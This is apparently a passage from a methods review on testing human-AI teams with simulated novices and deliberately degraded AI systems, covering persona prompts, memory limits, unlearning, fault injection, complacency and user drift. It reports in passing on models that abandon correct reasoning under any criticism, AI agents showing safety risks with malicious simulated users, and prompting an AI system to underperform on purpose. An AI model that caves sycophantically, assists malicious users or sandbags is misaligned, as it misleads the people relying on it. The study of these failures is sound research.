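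Another experiment supports the first half of this explanation. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave seven models a pupil's wrong answer to a maths problem without stating the misconception behind it. The model then received one of three kinds of feedback from a teacher: targeted feedback that addressed the misconception, misaligned feedback that addressed a different one, or generic feedback that said only that the answer was wrong. If $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the shares of answers that the model corrected after each kind, the Selective Flip Score is

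$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

The score is close to 1 for a pupil who changes the answer only after relevant help, and close to 0 for one who changes it after any criticism. On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 73% of its answers after targeted feedback, 68% after misaligned feedback and 59% after generic feedback, for a score of about 0.09. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B corrected 96%, 94% and 93%, for a score of 0.02. The models that could solve more problems without help had lower scores. They seem to have treated any criticism as a cue to solve the problem properly.

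Asking the models to explain their wrong answer first did not help. Several, especially the stronger ones, gave a coherent explanation based on the right misconception and then abandoned it as soon as the teacher objected. The score rests on an assumption about how real pupils respond to the three kinds of feedback, which Do and colleagues did not measure.

No study has tested the same models on the same task with both a loose prompt and an explicit profile, so the reconciliation is still a hypothesis. Xu and colleagues' comparison is also biased against GPT-5.3-chat, because it used only test cases that GPT-5.3-chat had already failed. A model with different weak points would fail fewer of those cases even if it leaked just as often overall.

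The effect of extra reasoning seems to be separate from that of capability. GPT-5.5 repeated slightly fewer leaks with high reasoning effort than without reasoning when the question stood alone, but more in a conversation. For now, a strong model with an explicit profile and little extra reasoning is probably the best starting point for a simulated novice, provided the researcher tests it in conversations.

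### Limiting what the model can use

Knowledge-bounding methods withhold information from the model instead of asking it to pretend not to know it. Balog and Bakken based one such method, the Cognitively Bounded User Simulator, on the limited working memory of young readers. The model first reads the text and writes down a few facts. The software then removes the text, and the model answers from those facts alone. The model notes up to four facts before seeing the question in the single-pass version, and up to two after seeing it in the targeted version. Balog and Bakken took these limits from psychological research and did not fit them to the pupils' answers.

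The single-pass version reduced the gap between the simulated average and the pupils' average to between 0.031 and 0.129, depending on the model, compared with between 0.269 and 0.298 under the persona prompt. The targeted version reduced the gap much less, to between 0.226 and 0.281. The single-pass version also reduced the divergence from the pupils' spread to between 0.086 and 0.188.

Neither version predicted well which questions real pupils find hard. Balog and Bakken correlated each question's difficulty for simulated pupils with its difficulty for real ones. The correlation between two halves of the real pupils was 0.895. Random guessing reached 0.409, presumably because some question formats are harder for both guessers and children. The single-pass version scored below guessing with all six models, at 0.224 to 0.377. The targeted version beat guessing with four of the six, but its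 best result was only 0.455. The memory limit therefore produced about as many mistakes as real pupils make, but often on different questions.

The number of facts seems to matter more than which facts the model keeps. When Balog and Bakken had two models list twelve facts and kept four at random, the results were about as good. A researcher could therefore vary the reader's competence by changing only the number of facts. But the remaining facts are accurate and relevant because a capable model wrote them. A child may remember a detail wrongly or miss the point. The limit also represents only one weakness, so in a test with nurses it would produce a forgetful nurse rather than an inexperienced one.

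Software can also check replies before they reach the conversation. In MATHVC, a simulated classroom that Yuan and colleagues describe, each pupil has a restricted version of the maths problem with errors built in. If a planned reply mentions a variable missing from that version, the software blocks it or has the model try again. This works for a maths problem with a few variables, but would be hard to do for everything a trainee nurse doesn't know.

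Machine unlearning goes further and changes the model itself, by training it to lose specific knowledge. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, applied it to Mistral-7B, a small language model, using 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python programming. They chose 16 common topics, trained the model to forget between 10% and 50% of the questions on them, and tested it on other questions from the same topics. The model answered about 85% of these correctly before unlearning, about 75% after being trained to forget 10% of the questions, and less than 50% after being trained to forget 40% or more.

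Unlearning lets the researcher adjust the simulated person's competence, and a persona prompt can't bring back knowledge that the model no longer has. However, the training replaced each correct answer with three plausible wrong ones, so the model may have learned false beliefs instead of losing true ones. A novice with false beliefs will argue with an AI system that a merely uninformed novice would believe. Unlearning can also damage nearby skills, so Song and colleagues trained the model to keep its performance on a separate set of 441 questions. They compared the resulting model with the unmodified one and left the comparison with novice prompts to later work.

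### Training on real people's mistakes

A researcher can also train a model on records of what real people got wrong. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) reports that much of this work is in mathematics, where researchers have trained models to predict pupils' errors. The main obstacle is that one person rarely leaves enough data to train on.

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model of each person in two stages. The first stage trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the pooled records of many people in one subject, so that it learns common mistakes and how people respond to advice. The second trains a separate copy of that model on each individual's records. The paper does this for 60 people: 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write English and 15 maths students. In chess, the first stage used 100,000 records from 100 players and the second used 1,000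 records per player. The English learners had only 73 records each.

Yang and colleagues tested the copies on records not used in training. Fidelity measures how well a copy matches what the person did, such as the chess move played, the kinds of error in an essay or the maths answer chosen. Responsiveness measures how often the copy reaches the correct answer after a tutor's advice. They compared the copies with GPT-5.4 prompted with each person's profile.

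| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Maths | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The gain in fidelity is large in chess, where records are plentiful, and small in the other two subjects. Even in chess, much of the gain does not require individual training. Maia2, which predicts human moves from the position and the player's rating, reached 0.45.

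The responsiveness scores are weak evidence of how realistic the copies are. Yang and colleagues scored each copy against the correct answer rather than what the person did after receiving advice, so a simulated student who immediately accepts every good hint gets a perfect score. This suits their purpose of training AI tutors, but a test of an unreliable AI system also depends on how people respond to bad advice, which the scores don't measure.

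A model trained on an individual learns that person's style as well as their skill. Yang and colleagues show a position in which three players made three different moves, and models trained on each of them reproduced all three. Models of a weak and a strong player may therefore differ in more than skill, as in the simulated tank battle. Maia2 lets the researcher change the rating directly, but in that position it predicted the same move for all three players.

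Researchers can choose which mistakes a model learns by training it on invented examples. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) generates faulty reasoning for training by requiring that misconceptions and wrong answers be consistent with each other. Do and colleagues trained two small models on invented replies in which a pupil changes the answer only after relevant feedback. This raised the Selective Flip Score of Qwen3-4B by 0.555 on arithmetic problems. The smallest gain was 0.090, for Llama-3.1-8B on a set with finer distinctions between misconceptions. However, a model trained this way learns how its trainers think pupils behave, which still has to be checked against real pupils.

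### A weaker model

Replacing a strong model with a weaker one seems like a simple way to simulate a less competent person, because a model can't use a skill it lacks. Some research on AI oversight similarly uses a weaker model in place of a human judge.

Simulating a novice with a weaker model requires a much weaker one. All six of Balog and Bakken's models scored above 0.95 with the persona prompt, including the older and cheaper GPT-4o-mini, and Mistral-7B could answer most of the Python questions before Song and colleagues altered it. A model weak enough to match a ten-year-old's reading score may be unable to follow a profile or hold a conversation. Its gaps will also differ from a person's. A small model might be able to name a thousand drugs but lose track of a three-step instruction, while a trainee nurse would follow the instruction but know far fewer drug names.

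Changing the model that plays the simulated person changes tone, vocabulary and readiness to agree along with competence, so it is a poor way to compare a novice with an expert. It is still useful as a second test, because a result that holds when two quite different models play the same novice is less likely to be a quirk of either one.

### Errors at a set rate

The most exact way to set a score is to let the model answer normally and then replace some of its correct answers with wrong ones. If the model's accuracy is $a_0$ and the target is $a^*$, each correct answer should be changed with probability

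$$\frac{a_0 - a^*}{a_0}$$

Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.966 and the real pupils averaged 0.687, so the probability needed to match the pupils' average is (0.966 − 0.687)/0.966, or about 29%. Balog and Bakken tried this with two models and came within 0.001 of that average.

They conclude that this method fails to reproduce the distribution of pupils' scores, but on that measure it was nearly as good as their own, with a divergence of 0.102 and 0.093 for the two models, compared with 0.093 and 0.086 for the single-pass memory limit. Much of the improvement over the persona prompt seems to come from getting the average right. The method's main weakness is that a random change is as likely on the easiest question as on the hardest. The rank correlation with real difficulty was only 0.065 and 0.090, compared with about 0.30 for the memory limit. The driver model with a fixed rate of distraction has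 the same weakness.

A researcher who has real answers can reduce this problem by setting a separate error rate for each question. The injected errors still have no reasoning behind them, so if the AI system asks the simulated person to explain a changed answer, the model has to invent a reason or correct itself. Injected errors are therefore best suited to tests where only the answer matters, such as measuring how often an AI system notices that its user has entered a wrong number.

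### A manipulation check for a novice setting

Whatever the method, the researcher needs to show that the simulated novice behaves like a novice before the main test begins. Suppose the main test is whether a maths assistant that sometimes makes mistakes misleads novices more than experts. The researcher has the answers of 400 real third-graders to 30 subtraction questions, 15 of which require borrowing. A group of 200 simulated novices with Raphael's profile and a group of 200 simulated experts answer the same questions. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

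The real pupils have a mean score of 0.60, the simulated novices 0.61 and the simulated experts 0.96. The researcher splits the real pupils into two halves and finds that their means differ by 0.02. The novices differ from the real pupils by less than that, so they pass. The gap of 0.35 between novices and experts shows that the competence setting took effect.

**Spread.** The standard deviation of the scores is 0.18 for the real pupils and 0.06 for the simulated novices. Some spread comes from luck alone. If every novice has the same chance $p_q$ of answering question $q$ correctly, the standard deviation over $n$ questions is

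$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_q p_q(1-p_q)}$$

The simulated novices get 97% of the 15 questions without borrowing right and 25% of the 15 with borrowing. Chance alone would give the number of correct answers a variance of 15 × 0.97 × 0.03 + 15 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 3.25, so the fraction correct would have a standard deviation of 0.06. That accounts for all of the spread in their scores, so the 200 novices are in effect one pupil tested 200 times. The researcher needs several profiles, including pupils who can borrow except when there is a zero and pupils who can't borrow at all.

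**Type of error.** Raphael's method predicts a specific wrong answer to each question, such as 351 for 325 − 74 and 356 for 402 − 158. On borrowing questions, 70% of real pupils' wrong answers match the prediction, compared with 95% of the simulated novices'. The novices make the right kind of mistake but too consistently, since real pupils also miscount and misread. Injected errors would have matched too rarely, because they are randomly chosen wrong numbers.

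**Stability over turns.** The researcher has the simulated novices talk with a reliable assistant about other topics for 20 turns, then gives them new borrowing questions. Their accuracy rises from 25% to 60% without any teaching. A small group of real pupils, who can safely take part in the same conversation, goes from 27% to 30%. When the researcher also tries the three kinds of feedback, the real pupils correct 50% of their answers after targeted feedback, 15% after misaligned feedback and 10% after generic feedback, for a Selective Flip Score of 0.375. The simulated novices correct 90%, 80% and 85%, for a score of 0.075.

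| Check | Real pupils | Simulated novices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.60 | 0.61 | Pass |
| Standard deviation | 0.18 | 0.06 | Fail |
| Wrong answers that match the misconception | 70% | 95% | Too regular |
| Accuracy on borrowing after 20 turns | 30% | 60% | Fail |
| Selective Flip Score | 0.375 | 0.075 | Fail |

A researcher who looked only at the mean would have accepted these novices. In the main test, they would have improved at subtraction during the conversation and noticed more of the assistant's mistakes, so the assistant would have seemed safer for novices than it is. The researcher should revise the profiles and repeat the check with new questions, using limits fixed in advance. The researcher should also run the stability check with the unreliable assistant, because one assistant may cause more leakage than the other, which would be a case of user drift.

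## Setting the competence and robustness of the AI system

Once the simulated novices behave like novices, the researcher needs an AI system that is wrong, slow or cut off from its tools to a known degree. Where the researcher makes such a change largely determines what it tests. A change to what reaches the AI system, such as a broken tool or a hostile user, tests robustness, because the system could detect the problem and work around it. A change to the model itself, or to its answers before they reach the person, lowers competence. If the researcher replaces an answer after the model has written it, the AI system cannot recover, so the test measures only how the person reacts.

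| Change | How the researcher makes it | What it changes or tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | Replace the model | Competence | Tone and speed change too |
| Wrong answers at a set rate | Alter some correct answers before the person sees them | Competence | Errors land on easy and hard questions alike |
| Missing or false information | Delete or alter documents or readings | Robustness | The system may know the answer anyway |
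| Tool failure | Return an error message or a wrong result | Robustness | The system may never use the tool |
| Delay | Hold back a tool's result or the system's reply | Robustness | A simulated person does not feel the wait |
| Difficult or hostile user | Change the simulated user's wording or goals | Robustness | The task may change along with the user |

The same fault can count against either the system's competence or its robustness. If a hospital's drug database is out of date all year, stale data is normal there, so the errors it causes count against the system's competence in that hospital.

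### Weaker models and wrong answers

Swapping in a weaker model is the easiest change to make, but as on the human side, it alters tone and other habits along with competence. This is a problem when the researcher wants to measure the effect of accuracy alone, but not when the question is whether a cheaper model would be safe in the same job, because all of the model's behavior matters there.

To isolate accuracy, the researcher can keep the strong model and alter some of its correct answers, using the same formula as for injected human errors. Lowering an AI system from 95% to 70% accuracy means altering 0.25/0.95, or about 26%, of its correct answers. As with simulated people, random changes fall on easy questions as often as on hard ones. These errors are easier to spot than a real model's, so the simulated person will catch more of them than a real user would catch of a real model's errors.

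Altered answers also cause trouble in conversation, because the model that wrote the correct answer may restore it if the person asks "Are you sure?" Putting the altered answer into the model's record of the conversation helps, but the model may still detect the mistake and apologise. A reasonable compromise is to take wrong answers that a weaker model gave to the same questions and have the strong model rewrite them in its own style. This keeps the questions and tone the same and uses errors that a real system made.

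### Telling a model to act incompetent

A researcher could also prompt the AI system to make mistakes. Like a model prompted to act as a novice, the system still has the knowledge, and it may make absurd errors, sound unsure when it makes them, or slip back into giving correct answers.

A system with a real fault has no information that its answer is wrong. If a tool returns last week's price, the system repeats it as confidently as it would repeat the correct one, so its tone doesn't warn the user. Most tests of unreliable AI are meant to reproduce this situation.

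Written profiles also tend to change several things at once. Volkova, Cassani and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI for Decision Advantage*, ran 64 simulations of search-and-rescue teams, with members high or low in ability and high or low in commitment to the team. They describe members with low ability and high commitment as struggling with both their tasks and clear communication. If a team with such members does badly, low skill and poor communication are equally good explanations. They also claim that a team keeps 80% of its effectiveness with one low-competence member and deteriorates exponentially with two, but they report no data for this.

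No published study seems to have compared a model prompted to fail with the same model under a real fault. Until one does, such prompts are best used only to simulate an AI system that underperforms on purpose.

### Fault injection

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how a system responds. Engineers have long done this with conventional software, and researchers now do it with AI agents by placing software between the agent and its tools. When the agent calls a tool, this software can pass on the real result, change it, delay it or return an error.

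*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 tasks that require several tool calls, in settings such as a file system, a trading platform and travel booking. Each trial had at most one fault, and the tools worked normally afterwards. In three of the four types of fault, which were "loud", the agent received an error message because a tool timed out, was missing, or rejected a call as if someone had renamed one of its inputs. In the fourth, "quiet" type, the call succeeded but returned a wrong result, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

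The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault and 58.8% of trials with a quiet one. They also did so in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, partly because the test environments produce errors of their own. Loud faults raised the rate by 64.5 percentage points over this baseline, and quiet faults raised it by 32. These figures are approximate because a language model labeled the trials, and it agreed with a human's labels on 85.9% of the 92 trials compared.

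Kraishan also compared reasoning models, which reason at length before answering, with ordinary models from the same family. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often, changed their plan after a fault 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. In one pair of models, adding a line to the prompt that asked the agent to check each result made no difference. Earlier work by Sun and colleagues, which Kraishan cites, found that a short warning about the tool did help. The two studies used different tasks and wording, so a researcher can't assume that a warning will or won't work.

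The most useful result for anyone designing such a test is that two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A researcher who attributed every difference between a faulty run and a single fault-free run to the fault would therefore include many differences that arise by chance. Against that 63.3% baseline, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%.

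Injected faults do not always reach the agent. In Kraishan's study, the missing-tool fault took effect in only 71% of its trials, because in the rest the agent never called the tool at the right point. Kraishan excluded those trials, which leaves a selected group to compare with all of the clean runs. It would be fairer to compare the remaining trials with clean runs in which the agent called the same tool.

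### Choosing realistic faults

Kraishan chose the four faults to compare loud faults with quiet ones. Predicting performance in actual use also requires faults in realistic proportions. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) takes its mix of faults from bug reports, using a language model to classify 57,240 discussion threads about tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools. In this mix, 71.2% of faults are explicit errors, 19.1% are wrong or malformed results without an error message, and 9.7% are delays or missing replies.

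The mix also specifies how long a fault lasts. A permanent fault recurs on every call until someone repairs it, a transient one disappears by itself, and an intermittent one comes and goes. Permanent faults make up 91.3% of the mix. They are probably less common in practice, because people are more likely to report a fault that keeps happening than one that goes away. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call the mix a stress test. An agent that recovers from a transient fault by retrying may be unable to recover from a permanent one, so a result for one kind is weak evidence about the other.

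One study ran two models of different sizes from the same family, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, inside three kinds of agent software. Each combination attempted 25 tasks three times under three conditions: without the injection software, with the software passing everything through unchanged, and with the software injecting faults. The second condition is a good control because it shows whether the software itself disturbs the agent, and it made no detectable difference. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. It still fell by 57% among runs that finished both with and without faults, so crashes explain little of the loss.

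The larger model was no more robust than the smaller one. It kept about the same share of its fault-free score and finished 91.1% of its runs under faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model. The confidence interval for that gap runs from −0.2 to 9.3 points, so the difference may be due to chance. Two models from one family are too few to show whether size ever helps, but the result is a reason to measure competence and robustness separately. The kind of agent software seemed to matter more than model size, though Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

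In 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition, no fault took effect. Excluding those runs raises the loss in score from 60% to 67%. In 17 of the 55, the agent made no tool calls and gave a plausible answer from memory. These runs make the agent look robust, although it never encountered the fault. Logging which faults took effect serves the same purpose for the AI system as the manipulation check does for the novices.

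Longer tasks meet more faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets the fault rate per tool step, at values from 0 to 0.5. If each of $n$ steps fails independently with probability $\lambda$, the chance of at least one fault in a task is

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^n$$

If each step has a 0.1 chance of a fault, the chance of meeting at least one fault is 27% in a task with three steps and 65% in a task with ten. An agent that takes more steps because it double-checks its work will meet more faults than a careless one, and may therefore look less robust. Researchers can avoid this by injecting exactly one fault per task, as Kraishan did, or by reporting results according to the number of faults met.

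A researcher can also start from a recorded run. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records an agent's run with working tools, then repeats it with one tool response altered. The software replays the recorded responses while the agent makes the same calls, and switches to the live tools once the agent's calls differ. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used a wrong result. Comparing the two runs comes close to a counterfactual, except that the model's random word choices may also differ between them.

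### Delays and difficult users

Delays are easy to inject but hard to test with a simulated person. A real user who waits 30 seconds may get impatient, switch to another task or act without the AI system's advice. A language model playing that user receives the reply as the next piece of text, however long it took to arrive. Nguyen and colleagues note that many current human digital twins can represent the order of events but not the time between them. A simulation with its own clock partly solves this. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) describes VirT-Lab, a platform for simulated teams where actions take a certain number of time steps and the mission has a time limit. A slow AI teammate can therefore cause the team to miss a rescue, even if no simulated person gets impatient.

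Users can also create bad conditions for the AI system. An ordinary user may be vague, leave out a key fact or change their mind, and a malicious one may try to get the system to cause harm. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2024) simulate both benign and malicious users in *HAICosystem*. One language model plays the user, and another plays an AI agent with simulated tools, such as a patient records system. A malicious user might try to get into another patient's file. The agents showed safety risks in more than half of the simulations, and generally more often with malicious users.

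Comparing benign and malicious users can change the task along with the user. If benign users ask about their own appointments and malicious ones ask for other people's records, the second request is riskier whoever makes it. To isolate the effect of intent, the researcher can keep the request the same and change who makes it and why. For example, a nurse treating a patient and a stranger pretending to be that nurse could both ask for the patient's file. The agent should help the nurse and refuse the stranger, so this design also exposes an agent that looks safe only because it refuses everybody.

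### The DARPA-funded team design

In the experiment that Nguyen and colleagues planned with DARPA funding, the digital twins are high or low in openness, agreeableness and readiness to trust AI, and the AI agent is high or low in transparency and competence. A highly transparent agent explains the information and reasoning behind each decision, while a less transparent one only announces the decision. A highly competent agent does its tasks correctly and on time, while a less competent one gives inaccurate information or fails to finish.

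They expected twins with high settings on the three traits to start with more trust in the AI agent and to gain trust more easily. They also expected trust to rise over time with a competent agent and fall with an incompetent one, and to fall less when the agent explained itself.

Some of these predictions are easier to satisfy than others. If a prompt describes a person as trusting AI readily and the model then reports high initial trust, this serves only as a manipulation check, showing that the model followed the prompt. It would be more informative to measure how quickly trust falls after a mistake and whether an explanation slows the fall, provided the prompt doesn't imply those results too.

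The low-competence condition also combines two faults: failing to finish tasks and giving wrong information. People can see that a task is unfinished and take it over, but they may act on wrong information without realizing it is wrong. Testing the faults in separate conditions would show which one causes the harm.

Researchers in the same programme later ran experiments of this kind on VirT-Lab. FAIS Lab's *VirT-Lab Project* (2025) reports about 700 simulations of teams made up of two digital twins and one AI agent, on missions such as finding and moving victims. The lab reports that the AI agent's reliability and the twins' readiness to trust were both critical to how the teams worked and whether they succeeded. It also says reliable AI made communication more efficient, but gives no effect sizes. With five settings at two levels each, a full cross has 32 conditions, so 700 runs would provide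 about 22 per condition, enough to detect large effects but few subtle ones.

A 2025 conference paper on the platform varied the same three traits, along with the AI agent's reliability and transparency. According to its abstract in ICAR-CNR's *Scientific Publications*, reliability significantly affected how team members communicated and helped each other, and the twins' personalities affected trust and coordination. The paper is consistent with the lab's account, though both describe only simulated people.

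One VirT-Lab result shows why the choice of task matters. Almutairi and colleagues switched off parts of the simulation one at a time while five agents tried to rescue 35 victims. Without memory, the agents still rescued everyone but needed about 1,062 time steps instead of 731. Without help in finding routes, they rescued only 14. Without any communication, they rescued all 35 in about 718 steps, slightly fewer than when they could talk. Each setup had only three runs, so the small improvement may be due to chance. But if a team can succeed without talking, an AI teammate that gives false or unexplained advice has little opportunity to do harm. Finding no effect of transparency on such a mission would therefore be weak evidence that transparency doesn't matter in others.

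### Why both sides need to vary

Simple arithmetic shows why it is risky to change only one side. Suppose an AI system answers questions and a person checks each answer. Let $a$ be the AI system's accuracy, $d$ the chance that the person corrects a wrong answer, and $f$ the chance that the person spoils a correct one. The final answer is right if the AI system was right and the person left the answer alone, or if the AI system was wrong and the person corrected it:

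$$T = a(1-f) + (1-a)d$$

The table shows the team's accuracy when $f$ = 0.02, with a novice who corrects 30% of the AI system's errors and an expert who corrects 80%.

| AI accuracy | Novice ($d$ = 0.3) | Expert ($d$ = 0.8) | Gain from expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77.6% | 92.6% | 15.0 points |
| 95% | 94.6% | 97.1% | 2.5 points |

The gain from expertise is the change in $d$ multiplied by $1-a$, the AI system's error rate, because the person can only correct errors that occur. Expertise therefore matters a great deal with the 70% system but hardly at all with the 95% system, and a researcher who tested only one of them would reach a conclusion that doesn't hold for the other. The benefit of a better AI system also depends on the person's expertise. Replacing the 70% system with the 95% system adds 17 points for novices but only 4.5 for experts.

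The table also shows that the novice makes the better system slightly worse, since 94.6% is less than the 95% it achieves alone. Checking helps only when the errors that the person corrects outnumber the correct answers that the person spoils, which means that

$$(1-a)d > af$$

With $a$ = 0.95 and $f$ = 0.02, $d$ must be above 0.38. An experiment that changed only the AI system's accuracy and kept an expert in place would not reveal this.

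The formula assumes that the person wants the right answer. If the user is malicious, more skill makes the outcome worse. The formula also assumes that every error is equally likely to be corrected. If a person catches nearly all obvious errors but few subtle ones, $d$ depends on the mix of errors, and two AI systems with the same accuracy can produce different results.

### When people stop checking

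The formula's most serious weakness is that it treats $d$ as a fixed property of the person. People check less when a system has been reliable, so raising $a$ can lower $d$.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The automation's reliability stayed constant for one group and switched between high and low every ten minutes for another. After about 20 minutes, the first group detected far fewer of the automation's failures than the second. When monitoring was the volunteers' only task, they detected failures well in either condition. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having other tasks, so a simulated person whose only job is to check answers may never show it.

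That experiment shows that people pay less attention when a system is steadily reliable, and research the NTSB cited in the Tempe case shows that they also do so when failures are rare. A visible mistake can have the opposite effect. Nguyen and colleagues cite work in which people overestimated unfamiliar automation at first and undervalued an AI system after it made errors. So $d$ depends on what the person has recently seen as well as on the system's average accuracy.

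Complacency can cancel the benefit of a better AI system. Suppose that a person corrects 80% of errors when the system is 90% accurate, with $f$ still 0.02. The team's accuracy is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.8, or 96.2%. An upgrade then makes the system 95% accurate. If the person keeps checking as before, the team reaches 97.1%, a gain of 0.9 points. If the person relaxes and corrects only 30% of errors, it drops to 94.6%, a loss of 1.6 points from a better AI system. The upgrade pays off only if $d$ stays above 0.62. (These numbers are invented. Real values of $d$ depend on the task and have to come from people.)

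Even a person who stays vigilant may correct a smaller share of a better system's errors. As a system improves, the easy mistakes often disappear first, and those that remain may be difficult for people too. An experiment that alters answers at random won't show this effect.

Asking simulated people how much they trust the AI system is a poor way to measure $d$, and it is better to count how many errors they correct. Nguyen and colleagues cite analyses that cast doubt on how closely people's stated trust matches their behavior, and evidence that busy people accept more of a machine's suggestions without necessarily trusting it more.

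A language model playing a supervisor doesn't get bored over a long shift, so it may not become complacent. The agents in Kraishan's study accepted many plausible wrong values, but probably not out of complacency, because half of the quiet faults occurred by the second step, when the agents had hardly any experience of the tool working well. A researcher could write complacency into the persona, but the degree of complacency would then be an assumption of the experiment instead of a finding.

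The researcher can look for complacency by giving two groups of simulated people different histories and then the same test. One group checks 200 answers from a system that is 90% accurate, and the other checks 200 from a system that is 99% accurate. Both have a second task to do at the same time. Then both groups check the same 100 answers, ten of which are wrong. Any difference in how many errors they correct comes from the history, since everything else is the same. Real volunteers can do the same experiment safely with puzzles. If the volunteers become less careful after the more accurate system and the simulated people don't, the simulation will make highly reliable AI look safer than it is.

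## Checking that only the intended variable changed

Comparing a reliable AI system with an unreliable one only works if the same simulated people interact with both. Identical persona prompts don't guarantee this, because the language model simulating a person infers their unstated traits from the whole conversation, including what the AI system writes.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two health-coaching agents. The simulated user is a 30-year-old man in both conditions. Agent 1 discusses his exercise in technical terms, and Agent 2 uses general ones. To keep the conversation coherent, the model simulating the user may reply to Agent 1 as a serious athlete and to Agent 2 as someone less active. If the user reports more satisfaction with Agent 2, that agent may be the better coach, or the user simulated in that condition may be easier to please.

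A real man's training history would be the same whichever agent he met, because it came before the conversation. In the simulation, the model fills in that history during the conversation, so it can differ between agents, which is a form of user drift. Changes in mood, knowledge or trust in AI that result from coaching are not drift, because coaching can also change these in a real person and the researcher wants to measure those changes.

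Changing the simulated person can also cause drift. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* reports experiments in which changing only the person's attitude to risk also changed unrelated choices, such as the color of a phone case.

Reading the transcripts is unlikely to reveal the problem, because the athlete and the less active man are both believable. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compares how realistic simulated answers look with how accurately they predict the effect of an intervention. Realism and accuracy were only weakly related, and making the answers more realistic sometimes made the estimated effects less accurate.

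### How drift biases an average

Lin and colleagues describe the fault with four symbols. $A$ is the condition, here 0 for Agent 1 and 1 for Agent 2. $Y$ is the outcome, here satisfaction. $X$ stands for all of a person's traits, and $L$ for the traits that the prompt states. $P(X \mid L)$ is then the share of people with each full set of traits among those who match the prompt. In a randomised trial, the average outcome under condition $a$ is

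$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a) \mid L] = \sum_X \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a, X, L]\; P(X \mid L)$$

The first factor is the average satisfaction of people with traits $X$ who meet agent $a$. The second is the share of such people, which is the same for both agents because chance decides who meets which. The simulation computes something else:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a, L] = \sum_X \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a, X, L]\; P(X \mid A=a, L)$$

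Here the shares depend on the agent. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which mostly records people in circumstances they chose themselves. If athletes tend to seek out technical coaches, the model is more likely to simulate an athlete when the coach is technical, even though the researcher assigned the coach.

Suppose athletes report a satisfaction of 0.6 and everyone else 0.8, whichever agent they meet. (The numbers are invented.) The agents are equally good. But if the model turns 70% of users into athletes under Agent 1 and 40% under Agent 2, the averages differ:

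- Agent 1: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66
- Agent 2: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.72

Agent 2 appears to be better by 0.06, but this difference doesn't reflect a real effect. Running the simulation more times would only measure the false difference more precisely.

Drift can also reverse a real effect. Lin and colleagues show that

$$\tau^{\text{obs}} = \tau + \delta$$

where $\tau^{\text{obs}}$ is the difference that the simulation shows, $\tau$ is the true average effect, and $\delta$ is the difference that the change in population produces by itself. If Agent 2 actually lowered everyone's satisfaction by 0.04, the averages would be 0.66 and 0.68. The worse agent would still look better, because −0.04 + 0.06 = 0.02.

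### Negative control outcomes

A researcher can't see all the traits the model has inferred, but can ask about some of them. A negative control outcome is a trait that the intervention cannot affect in real people, such as race or citizenship. The researcher asks about it after the conversation in both conditions. If the answers differ, the model is simulating different people in the two conditions.

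A good negative control must also be related to the unstated traits that could bias the result. Citizenship would be a poor choice for the coaching test, because the model could play a citizen in both conditions but an athlete in one and a less active man in the other. Asking whether the user played competitive sport at school would work better.

Lin and colleagues measure the difference in answers with the total variation distance (TVD). If $Z$ is the answer to the negative control question,

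$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_z \left| P(Z=z \mid A=1, L) - P(Z=z \mid A=0, L) \right|$$

The distance is 0 when the answers have the same distribution in both conditions and 1 when the distributions don't overlap. In the coaching example, asking users whether they are athletes gives ½(|0.4 − 0.7| + |0.6 − 0.3|) = 0.3. Multiplying this by the 0.2 gap in satisfaction between athletes and others gives the false difference of 0.06. The same amount of drift in a trait unrelated to satisfaction would give the same distance but wouldn't bias the result.

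Chance alone keeps the measured distance above zero. Even if nothing had drifted, a yes-or-no trait with 50% odds would show an average distance of about 0.10 with 30 trials in each condition, and about 0.25 with five. A simple safeguard is to run two batches with the same agent and use the distance between them as the baseline.

Some negative controls are unsuitable. In one test, Lin and colleagues asked users who had discussed a book with an AI agent whether they had heard of it before the discussion, and acknowledge that the discussion itself may affect the answer. Refusals can instead hide a change. When a model refuses to state a person's race in both conditions, the answers match and the distance is low, even if the person's other traits have changed.

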